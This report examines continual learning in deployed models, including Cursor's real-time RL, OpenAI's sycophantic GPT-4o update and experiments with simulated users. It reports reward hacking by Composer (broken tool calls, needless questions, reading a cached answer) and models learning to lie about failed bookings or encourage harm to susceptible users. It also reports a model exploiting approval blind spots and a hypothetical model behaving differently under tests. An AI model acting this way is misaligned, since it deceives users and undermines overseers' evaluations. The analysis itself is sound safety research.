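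*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* measured how this caution affected results on 13 data streams. Each retrained model first handled a fifth of the examples as a canary, then all of them while the old model was kept ready to return. When the penalty for retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with deliberately corrupted data, the cautious policy rolled back some models but still did worse than policies that simply retrained.

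A likely reason is that the canary delayed good updates as well as bad ones. But the scoring counted every wrong prediction equally, so it couldn't represent a fault that takes a whole service down for three hours. The experiments are good evidence that canaries can make average performance worse, but they provide little evidence about rare, severe failures, which are the main reason to use a canary.

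Testing a new version is harder still when its output is text. Murphy and Underwood write that releasing a new model is often "more an exercise in vibes than anything else". They describe a 2025 talk in which a Microsoft speaker explained how the company checks new models for its Azure cloud service. Other language models judge the new model's answers, and Microsoft checks whether enough employees have clicked the equivalent of a thumbs up. Underwood, who had reviewed Google's outages five years earlier, now leads reliability at Anthropic.

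### When restoring the old version isn't enough

Cloudflare restored most of its service by going back to an old version of one file, and OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025. Rollback is harder when a faulty model has already influenced the data used to train its successors.

Suppose a video recommender retrains from scratch every hour on the last seven days of clicks. A faulty version shows almost everyone cartoons for six hours before the operator restores the previous weights. The clicks from those six hours now make up about 3.6% of the training data, and every retraining for the following week uses them. The operator can delete them, but only if the click log records which version chose each video. Deleting them also discards what the system learned in those six hours about new videos and new users.

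Some effects remain after the operator cleans the log. People may still be following cartoon channels, much as people in the experiment on X kept following accounts after they turned the ranking off. An undeclared consumer, meaning a system that uses the predictions without the operator's knowledge, may have trained its own model on the faulty ones, and the operator can't repair it without knowing it exists.

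Late detection makes these problems worse. An operator that finds a fault three days after it began needs a checkpoint at least that old, so daily snapshots like Monolith's help only if the company keeps several. An operator that suspects a fault can limit the damage by halting updates while engineers investigate. A two-day halt reduced accuracy only slightly in ByteDance's replay of old ad clicks, but a spam filter in the middle of an attack could lose much more accuracy in the same time.

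## Language models trained on live user behaviour

The software company Cursor trains language models on how programmers respond to their output, following the same cycle of prediction, reaction and update as the ad model. It has released new weights several times a day. This is the closest existing case to a frontier model that keeps learning, but nearly all the evidence about it comes from Cursor. OpenAI has given a more self-critical account of a chatbot update that went wrong after training on users' ratings. Researchers have studied similar training in experiments, but with simulated users, simple games or a simulated attacker instead of the public.

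### Cursor Tab's suggestions

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it in the code editor. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab or ignore it and keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. As with ads, the label (whether the programmer accepted the suggestion) usually arrives within seconds.

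Showing every prediction would distract people, because even a perfect model often can't know what someone is about to type. GitHub's competing product, Copilot, used a separate small model with 11 inputs to block suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to make Tab itself produce fewer unwanted suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

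0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

If Cursor's model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, its expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing suggestions above that threshold and nothing below it. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Cursor could move the threshold to 40% by changing the two rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code and suggest more.

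The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming both models received the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer interruptions. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions and rejected 70, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49.

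Cursor doesn't describe a controlled test behind these figures, so other differences between the two models may explain part of the change. Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of quality, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

### Why old reactions mislead

Tab learns through a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they earned high rewards and less likely if they earned low ones. The update follows this rule:

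direction of change = average of [reward × gradient of ln π(action | situation)]

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the model takes the action in that situation. The rule is correct only if the model being updated chose the actions in the average.

Suppose Tab can offer one of two suggestions, X or Y, at a certain point in the code. Programmers accept X 60% of the time and Y 50% of the time, so the average reward is 0.35 for X and 0.25 for Y. If the current model offers each half the time, the total rewards over 100 showings are 17.5 for X and 12.5 for Y, and the update favors X. But if the data comes from an older model that offered Y 90% of the time, the totals are 3.5 for X and 22.5 for Y, and the same update favors Y even though it is the worse suggestion.

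An ad model's old data becomes misleading when the world changes, but Tab's old data can mislead even if programmers behave exactly as before, because the model itself has changed. Cursor could correct for this by reweighting the old data, as Bing did with its randomized log, but the weights can become extreme when the old and new models differ a lot. Cursor chose instead to collect new data for every training step. Deploying a checkpoint and gathering users' reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive.

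### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a programmer's instructions. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In March 2026 they described training Composer on real users instead, which Cursor calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

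Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, uses them to update the weights, and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, Cursor releases the new checkpoint. The process takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. The tests can catch only the problems they cover, but Monolith's published design has no such safeguard for its one-minute updates.

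Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, among people who let the editor choose a model for them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Users send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and the first is a closer measure of usefulness than clicks are. But Cursor gives no sample size, duration or margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the differences are. The company also chose which measures to publish.

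Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looked for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. He called the method "pretty inefficient" because each update needs a very large amount of data and many processors sit idle while the data comes in.

Simulation also lets a developer have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and reward the attempts that did better than the rest. A real user asks once, and if the attempt fails, it's hard to tell whether the model did badly or the task was too difficult. Failures also waste the user's time. Cassano said the model has to be good before real-time RL can start, because otherwise nobody would use it and there would be no feedback. For Cursor, learning from users therefore supplemented ordinary training but couldn't replace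 it.

According to the same interview, Cursor sends distant data centers only the weights that a training step has changed. The full Composer 2 model takes up about a terabyte, and these transfers can be about 20 times smaller. ByteDance reduced its transfers in much the same way, by sending only the embedding rows that had changed.

### Two ways around a penalty

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking in the production system. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

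In the first case, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Each recorded failure made the model less likely to repeat what it had done, but broken calls never became less likely because those examples were discarded. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call isn't scored. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

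The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a reply with no edit couldn't be penalised for bad code. Composer increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and Cursor says the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

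Cursor deliberately uses the same effect in Tab's reward. Showing nothing earns zero, which is better than the expected reward for a suggestion with less than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor chose that threshold, whereas engineers unintentionally gave Composer a way to avoid penalties when they built its data pipeline and reward.

### Composer since March 2026

Cursor was still using real-time RL when Cassano gave the interview, a few weeks after Composer 2's release. He said the team was trying to shorten the cycle for now but would later have to lengthen it, because the model was taking on longer tasks. In March a typical user had responded within an hour. If an agent works alone for six hours, feedback on the finished job takes at least six hours to arrive, however fast the training is. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names longer tasks as the team's next aim.

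Cursor's later announcements emphasize other methods. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, describes using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and inserting written hints where the model had made mistakes. Reward hacking occurred in the synthetic tasks too. In one, Composer had to rebuild a deleted program feature, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, many of which recorded how developers work with agents. The model therefore learned from users, but in a training run before release. Its reinforcement learning took place in environments that Cursor and SpaceX had built. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7* don't mention real-time RL. The training for Grok 4.7 gave more weight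 to problems that take many hours.

Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor removed the documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 in July, although Composer 2.5 stayed on sale. Cursor has published no further results from real-time RL, and there is no public evidence that it has applied the method to the larger Grok models. None of this proves that Cursor has stopped using the method, since the announcement of a new model needn't describe how the company updates it afterwards.

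### Do users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the hacking is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas each attempted hack with real users "essentially becomes a bug report", because they want their work done and will object.

The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition its proponents state themselves. In both of Cursor's examples, it didn't. Programmers presumably disliked broken tool calls and needless questions, but the reward favored both until staff changed it. Cursor credits its monitoring, not complaints, with discovering the second problem. So users' displeasure helps only if it affects the reward or reaches someone looking for the problem.

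Users don't file bug reports about faults they like. Suppose Composer fixes a failing program by turning off a security check. The program runs, the programmer is pleased, and the edit stays in the code. Every measure in Cursor's A/B test could improve. People may discover the flaw a year later, when an attacker exploits it, and by then nobody will connect it to a particular reply. Programmers at least have tests and colleagues who review their code, while someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice often has no comparable check.

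### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company trained the update using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

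Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever ratings count for more than a third of the total.

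OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later statement, it said more cautiously that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, and called this an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that a training mix containing user ratings can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published a test that removes one change at a time.

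The faulty model passed most of its checks. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured it. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, and people who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in the test as well.

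The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was a discrete release, so GPT-4o's weights didn't keep changing in response to the weekend's conversations, and OpenAI had a complete earlier version to restore. A model updated every five hours, as Composer was, could have gone through about 14 more checkpoints in the three days between the end of the release and the start of the rollback, each trained on reactions to the one before. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to consider trials with volunteers. Those steps would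 be hard to complete in the five hours between updates.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

GPT-4o flattered people in general, but a model could also learn to behave badly only with people who respond well to bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly collected conversations, gave the best a simulated thumbs up and the worst a simulated thumbs down, and retrained the model on the results. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training.

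In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose tool always failed. The simulated customer couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the customer out of the trip. In other settings it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage drug use when the user wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

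The researchers then made only some users susceptible. In the therapy conversations, the model could see background information that hinted at whether someone was easily led. Even when just 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

A model trained on user approval can score higher by treating susceptible users differently. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. A model that encouraged everyone would please those 20 and annoy the other 980, while one that gave everyone sound advice would please the 980. A model that can tell the groups apart can please all 1,000. Compared with giving everyone sound advice, this would raise average approval by about two percentage points, which would look like a modest success to the operator. The result resembles a backdoor from a poisoning attack, except that no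 attacker is involved.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not consistently. With the booking assistant, this filter stopped the outright lies, but the model learned to steer customers away from booking instead, which is harder to recognize as harmful.

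Standard tests detected little of the harm. Models trained on the susceptible users' ratings often scored no worse than before on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding the safety examples improved some scores without removing the harm. The researchers could detect the more obvious cases by examining replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, but outside testers wouldn't normally have access to those conversations.

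Williams and colleagues used other language models to simulate the users instead of testing real people, partly for ethical reasons. They chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they concede that one setting was unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how often manipulation would arise in a commercial chatbot, but they show that ordinary training on approval can produce it without anyone intending it. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show whether it makes manipulation worse.

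The mechanism resembles the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which became more accurate by changing its readers. It doesn't require the lasting change in users that performative prediction describes, because a model can gain approval by finding users who already rate bad behaviour highly.

### Learning from written feedback

Some newer methods don't use ratings. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that a model often gets feedback in words, such as an error message, rather than as a score. In their method, developed at Microsoft, the model first reads records of its own past attempts and writes notes on what it has learned. Training then builds the notes into the weights.

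An operator could stop after the first stage and keep the notes as a memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents of this kind. Their weights stay frozen, and they learn from feedback after each task, which in the simplest case is a single bit recording success or failure. But notes take up space in the prompt, and Dong and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off as more were added.

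For the second stage, they use two copies of the model. The teacher is frozen and sees the notes *e*, while the student sees only the situation *x*. The student writes a response, and training reduces the difference between the two copies' probabilities for each token:

loss = average over tokens of KL(student's probabilities given *x* ‖ teacher's probabilities given *x* and *e*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose a note warns of a hole to the left. The teacher gives "left" a 10% chance and "right" 90%, while the student gives each 50%, so the loss is 0.51. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the loss falls to 0.04, and the student mostly avoids the hole without the note. Dong and colleagues then deploy the student, collect new attempts and repeat the process.

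The method was tested on two text games, using small models from the Qwen3 family that weren't told the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box to a target. Success rates rose over successive rounds, and by the third round one model's responses in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. The method also preserved more of the ability to follow unrelated instructions than a version that trained on responses the student hadn't generated itself. As with Tab, learning worked better when the data came from the current model.

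A game gives accurate feedback on whether the player fell into a hole, but people's comments are less reliable. If a customer thanks a booking assistant for a booking that never went through, the model might write in its notes that announcing success works well. Removing the numerical reward wouldn't prevent that mistake. However, people can read the notes before training starts, which they can't do with a change to billions of weights.

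### Learning against an attacker

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could keep learning while an attacker adapted to it. The model had to follow several complicated rules while another language model tried to talk it into breaking them. An untrained defending model kept to the rules in 54.3% of scenarios, and the attacks reduced this to 27.2%.

The system, whose name is short for "continual learning as a service", stores recent conversations and repeatedly trains a LoRA adapter on random samples of them. It loads the new adapter into the live model without a restart. The defender, Qwen3-8B, went through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20. The researchers compared three training algorithms with a method that put earlier examples in the prompt and didn't change the weights.

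| Method | Success on later, unseen blocks | Final success on all blocks | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not reported | 27.2% | not reported |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best score on an earlier block to its final score on that block. SDPO, which can learn from written feedback as well as from scores, did best on every measure. But the model had trained on all five blocks by the end, so 61.2% is a better guide than 75.2% to how it would handle new scenarios.

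Because data was scarce, the researchers used each conversation for several updates. With REINFORCE++, results improved as they raised the limit from one update per conversation to 25, but training collapsed at 50 because too much of the stored data came from versions of the model that differed from the current one. SDPO still worked at 50. Cursor avoids the problem by collecting new data for every step, which is practical with millions of users but not with 100 scenarios.

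Fallah and colleagues argue that a single round of fine-tuning wouldn't be enough against an attacker who keeps adapting, but their comparison doesn't include a model trained once and then frozen. It therefore shows that changing the weights worked better than adding examples to the prompt, not that the changes had to be continuous. The reward didn't depend on anyone's approval because a program checked whether the defender had kept to the rules, but most chatbot conversations have no such program.

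## Arguments about whether the comparison holds

People who write about language models that keep learning seldom discuss ad models or spam filters at length, but their arguments imply three views of those systems' record. The first is that it shows frequent updating is a manageable engineering problem. The second is that it is a warning about feedback loops, manipulation and safety tests that go out of date. The third is that it has little bearing on language models, which may learn through notes or personal add-ons while their shared weights stay fixed.

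### Updating as release engineering

Software companies constantly update their programs, testing each version before release and keeping the old one ready. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a guide for developers, applies similar safeguards to updates of a model's weights. New data can trigger a proposed update, but training needs separate approval. The operator releases only improvements supported by evidence and, after a failure, restores the system before learning resumes.

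Lee Robinson of Cursor describes A/B tests between checkpoints as an ordinary part of the company's training in *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). On the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, discussed Cursor's five-hour cycle with John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Beren Millidge of Zyphra. According to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), all three expect the gap between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour.

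The industrial record supports this side. ByteDance sends out new weights every minute, and most of the outages in Google's long-running pipeline had ordinary causes. Catastrophic forgetting may also be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that language models are trained in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. It also cites evidence that larger and pretrained models forget less. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

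But a few large stages differ from hundreds of small updates. O'Neill said that ordinary fine-tuning and distillation start to erode a model's general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that continuing to train the same base model eventually stops being worthwhile, so companies have to train a new one. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. If O'Neill and Millidge are right, continuously updated language models will still need an occasional full retraining, as many ad systems do. That would make updating more expensive but still manageable.

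A more serious weakness is that a release process can stop only the faults its tests measure. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users passed most of OpenAI's checks.

### Tests that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. It then learns from its users for six months and gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities, because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. The evaluators' report no longer describes the model people are using, even though nobody has attacked it.

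Training on user approval can also weaken CodeBot's refusals. Suppose 1,000 people object to a refusal and 990 of them have a good reason. If CodeBot complies, all 1,000 are satisfied, including the ten who want to break into somebody's computer. If each honest user gains $10 and each break-in costs $5,000, complying does $9,900 of good and $50,000 of harm. The users' approval reflects none of the harm, so training on it favors complying. CodeBot is hypothetical, but real models learned to misbehave in a similar way when Williams and colleagues trained them on feedback from simulated users.

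*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers can choose the material for ordinary post-training carefully, whereas a deployed model learns from whatever work people give it. The post compares this to jobs where employers reward billable hours and people can become less honest about how they spend their time. Safety training also loses the advantage of being the last training the model receives. And if an agent has built up months of memories, a laboratory can't easily fabricate an equivalent history for a test before release.

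The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted by Transformer, said that students learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin", and that earlier safety tests might become invalid if models kept learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI compared such models to social media, warning of a "rapid and personalized feedback loop" controlled by a company. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* notes that many alignment methods also assume a single, static base model.

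The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply certain rules only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that training compute becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do if the model gains abilities after release.

The claim that evaluations expire is logically sound, since a test of one set of weights doesn't guarantee how another set will behave. How fast they expire is unknown. In the older systems, some models lost accuracy within an hour while others stayed accurate for years. Field experiments on social media found much smaller changes in people than the more alarming simulations did. The industrial record is therefore better evidence that tests need repeating than that a model will drift rapidly into dangerous behaviour. The Oxford essay itself says continual learning at the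 frontier is probably still some way off.

### Learning without new weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes learning within a conversation, through an external store such as saved notes, and by changing a system's parameters. Many products already use the first two. If those are enough, evidence about changing a model's parameters matters much less.

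Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that many teams will begin with saved memories and revised instructions, because these are cheap, easy to inspect and reversible, and a person can approve each change. The LessWrong post calls it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public a model whose weights can drift without limit, especially if readable notes are good enough for most office work. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that combining notes, retrieval and later training on the notes' contents might be enough. It also says that updating weights separately for each user is expensive and technically difficult.

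Sutton and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any model that a model's approximations need continuous updating. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the LessWrong post, doubts that a model with fixed weights could invent new fields and keep centuries of new ideas in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Byrnes's objection is strong for open-ended research, but learning one company's procedures is a much smaller task.

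Notes can also create feedback loops. Suppose that after one late delivery, a purchasing agent notes that a supplier is unreliable and stops ordering from it. The agent then gets no further deliveries that could correct the note, just as the news site in the earlier example never discovered that its hidden headline was better. If a hundred agents share the notes, they all avoid the supplier. A manager can still read and delete the note. Fixed weights therefore make mistakes easier to undo, but the older systems remain relevant.

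### How to reason from a precedent

Whether the comparison holds depends largely on which precedents a person picks. The category "AI systems that learn from the public" includes both ByteDance's recommender, which serves millions of people, and Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within a day. Counting successes and failures wouldn't settle the question, because companies mostly publish successes and it isn't clear that Tay learned anything from its users.

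The comparison is more useful when one names the mechanism behind a failure and checks whether its conditions hold in the new case. For example, a wrong ranking can last indefinitely if the model's choices determine which outcomes enter the log, the model trains on that log, and no other source of data corrects it. An ad model meets all three conditions unless the operator explores. The purchasing agent meets them too, although it learns through notes. A model that writes code is partly protected, because an automatic test can reject a bad program however highly the model ranks it. But the test can't evaluate a solution that the model never tries.

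### Differences between ad models and language models

Some recommenders take up several terabytes, mostly in lookup tables, so size alone is a poor reason to dismiss the comparison with language models. Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which would take up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight.

A more important difference is how the weights are arranged. Monolith updates its lookup tables every minute but its dense network, which all users share, only once a day. Nearly all of a language model's weights are shared too. Monolith's one-minute schedule is therefore a better precedent for personal notes and adapters than for retraining the language model. This weakens the case for updating shared weights very quickly and supports designs that keep personal learning separate from them.

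Ad systems also get labels more easily than general models do. A click arrives within seconds and has one clear meaning, but most chatbot answers get no rating, and an agent's job may last for weeks. Experience with ads therefore probably overstates both how much frequent updates would help a general model and how quickly its operator would discover a mistake.

An ad model outputs just a probability, so a bad update can only make that number wrong. An update to a language model can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new data. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. That change was harmless, but fine-tuning models on narrow examples of misbehaviour has also made them misbehave in much broader settings. Ad systems provide little experience with such side effects, so their record makes updating a language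 model look safer than it is.

A single error can also do far more harm. A badly chosen ad wastes one showing, while an agent that can run commands might delete a customer's files. Suppose an update improves 10,000 answers by ten cents each and causes one loss of $5,000. The update would score better on almost any test of average quality, even though it leaves users $4,000 worse off overall. Card fraud is a closer comparison than advertising because each mistake costs more, but a bank can make up for a stolen payment with a refund, which wouldn't bring back deleted files.

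Whether one person's data affects strangers depends on the design. A click mostly affects the rows a recommender stores for that person and item, whereas a few people's votes can introduce a falsehood into a shared language model's answers to everyone. If each person has a separate adapter, the damage is limited to the person who caused it. Manipulation could therefore be a bigger or smaller problem for language models than for recommenders.

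Regressions are harder to measure in language models than in ad systems. An ad system can score every prediction before learning from the result, with almost no extra computation. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing a general model thoroughly after every update is infeasible, particularly if each user has a different version. If a million users each had a version that changed once a day, a one-minute test of each update would occupy about 700 machines full time, which a large company could afford. A five-hour test would take more than 200,000 machines. Quick checks of every update are therefore realistic, but they can cover only a small part of what a general model does.

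A language model may also be able to recognize a test or find a gap in its supervision. An ad model can exploit a flawed reward, but it has no information about how engineers check it. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents that included the model exploiting blind spots in an approval system. The incidents aren't evidence that continuous updating causes harm, but if such a model also trained on the results of its own work, successful workarounds could become more common. Ad models are a poor guide to that risk.

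### Coding help and medical advice

The same language model might help with both programming and medicine, but the conditions for learning from users are very different.

| Condition | Coding help | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the result arrives | Often within minutes | After days or years, if at all |
| Whether it shows the advice was right | Usually, if a failing test now passes | Often not, because many people recover anyway |
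| Who else checks | Automated tests and other programmers | A doctor, if the person sees one |
| Whether an error can be undone | Usually, if someone notices before the code is in use | Sometimes not |
| Trying alternatives at random | Easy on a copy of the code | Requires consent and ethical review |

Suppose a program fails a test, the model changes one line, and the test passes. The change very probably fixed the fault. Now suppose 100 people with a viral sore throat ask for advice, and 90 of them would recover within a week whatever they did. If the model tells them all to take antibiotics, which don't work against viruses, 90 people will report that they got better. A model trained on those reports would learn to recommend antibiotics more often, and updating it every hour would only make it learn this mistake sooner.

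For coding, the track record of ad models is a fairly good guide to faults that appear quickly, but a poor guide to security holes discovered a year later. Medical advice has more in common with card fraud detection, where labels come late and some never come. When medical guidelines change, giving a frozen model the new document is easier to check than training a model on patients' reactions.

Learning from pleasant conversations can also weaken a system's other abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a medical system that learns from empathetic dialogues and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. They also cite earlier work on medical devices that keep learning, which recommended monitoring the devices after approval and running standard tests as they learn. That is practical for a device that does one thing, such as finding tumors in scans, but a general chatbot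 has far more abilities to retest.

### Where weight updates may come first

Gradient Flow expects continuous weight updates to start in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback. It calls programming a natural fit because code compiles or fails, and developers accept a change or rewrite it. It also expects customer support to be an early market, since many conversations are similar and complaints are visible. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, argues that Cursor in particular is a good fit because its product and machine-learning staff work side by side and its product covers much of a programmer's work, from writing code to debugging.

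The LessWrong post suggests that the most freely changing models may stay inside AI companies, where they could work on hard research problems, while the companies release tested snapshots to the public. But if open-source developers released models that learned without limits and were clearly more capable, other companies would be under pressure to do the same.

These forecasts are consistent with the conditions for useful feedback, but predictions about timing deserve less confidence. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. By December there was no public sign of a flagship model whose shared weights learn continuously from its users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls continual learning a major unsolved problem in a transcript of a May investor meeting, though the company hasn't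 confirmed the transcript, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

### Proposed rules and their weaknesses

The Oxford essay suggests drift limits, under which a model must be tested again if it changes by more than a set, measurable amount from the version that evaluators tested. Choosing what to measure is difficult. For example, if the limit is a change in 1% of answers, an update could reverse all of a model's answers about one drug and still be within the limit.

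The essay also proposes looking inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding these features assume the model stays fixed, and the essay acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

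Update logs would help after an accident by recording what a model learned from. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer whose model doesn't discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. A log could show when the change began, which would help a court divide the blame. The court would still have to decide whether to hold the agent liable for an effect that only the developer had the expertise to foresee. Detailed logs of individual use also threaten privacy, and a list of training examples doesn't show how they combined to change billions of weights.

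Another proposal is to separate the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety. This looks easy in recommenders because their lookup tables are already separate. The Oxford essay concedes that language models have no such boundary, since the same weights hold both abilities and safety training. A developer could freeze the base model and let only an adapter learn, but the adapter can still change how the whole system answers. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who studies continual learning, told Transformer that models with several learning systems can become "really hard to control", because it is unclear which one made a mistake.

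Repeated evaluation is the simplest response, and companies have accepted it in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests, including tests after deployment, as a common element of such policies. But a model that changed every five hours would go through about 430 versions in three months, so quarterly tests would examine very few of them. If the tests also entered the training data, the model could learn to pass them without becoming safer. Evaluators can prevent this learning by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the copy could still recognize a test.

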